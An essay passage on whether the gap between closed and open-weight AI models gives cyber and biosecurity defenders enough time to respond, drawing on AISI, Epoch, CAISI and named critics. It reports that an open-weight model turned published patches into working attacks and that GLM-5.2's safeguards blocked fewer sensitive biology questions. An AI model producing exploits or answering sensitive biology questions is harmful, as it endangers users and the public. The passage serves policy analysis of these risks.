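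Even a fair comparison of how fast gunpowder and AI spread leaves out how fast defenders can respond. The rulers who first restricted handguns had decades to see whether their bans worked. An ability that spreads in six months is dangerous mainly if defenders need longer than that to guard against it.

### Is half a year enough?

AISI argues that the lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare. While only closed models have a dangerous ability, their developers can restrict it and give trusted defenders early access. Defenders can then use the models to find and fix weaknesses before an equally capable open-weight model makes the restrictions ineffective.

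Finding a weakness in that time is easier than protecting users from it. A repair only protects people who have installed it, and publishing it can show attackers where the weakness was. Epoch reported in October 2026 that an open-weight model had turned published security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, who says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

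Defenders can use open-weight models too. The AI platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Clem Delangue, who runs the company, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos thinks he overstates this. They disagree partly about who the defender is, since an AI company has skilled staff who can change its systems in a day.

Polls by Epoch and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But three months is a short time, and a poll of individuals would miss many attacks on companies. The polls also can't show whether good defences prevented a rise or attackers have not started yet.

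Open-weight models catch up with leading models in less time than it takes to run a good trial in biology. On Epoch's index, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored slightly above OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the leading models of mid-2025. Anyone could therefore download a model of roughly that general ability before Hong and colleagues had published their results. Kimi K2.5 may have been weaker in biology, but CAISI later found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it was compared with. Defenders in biology get more time from the work that remains after the download, which most of the Cambridge novices did not finish within eight weeks even with a laboratory provided.
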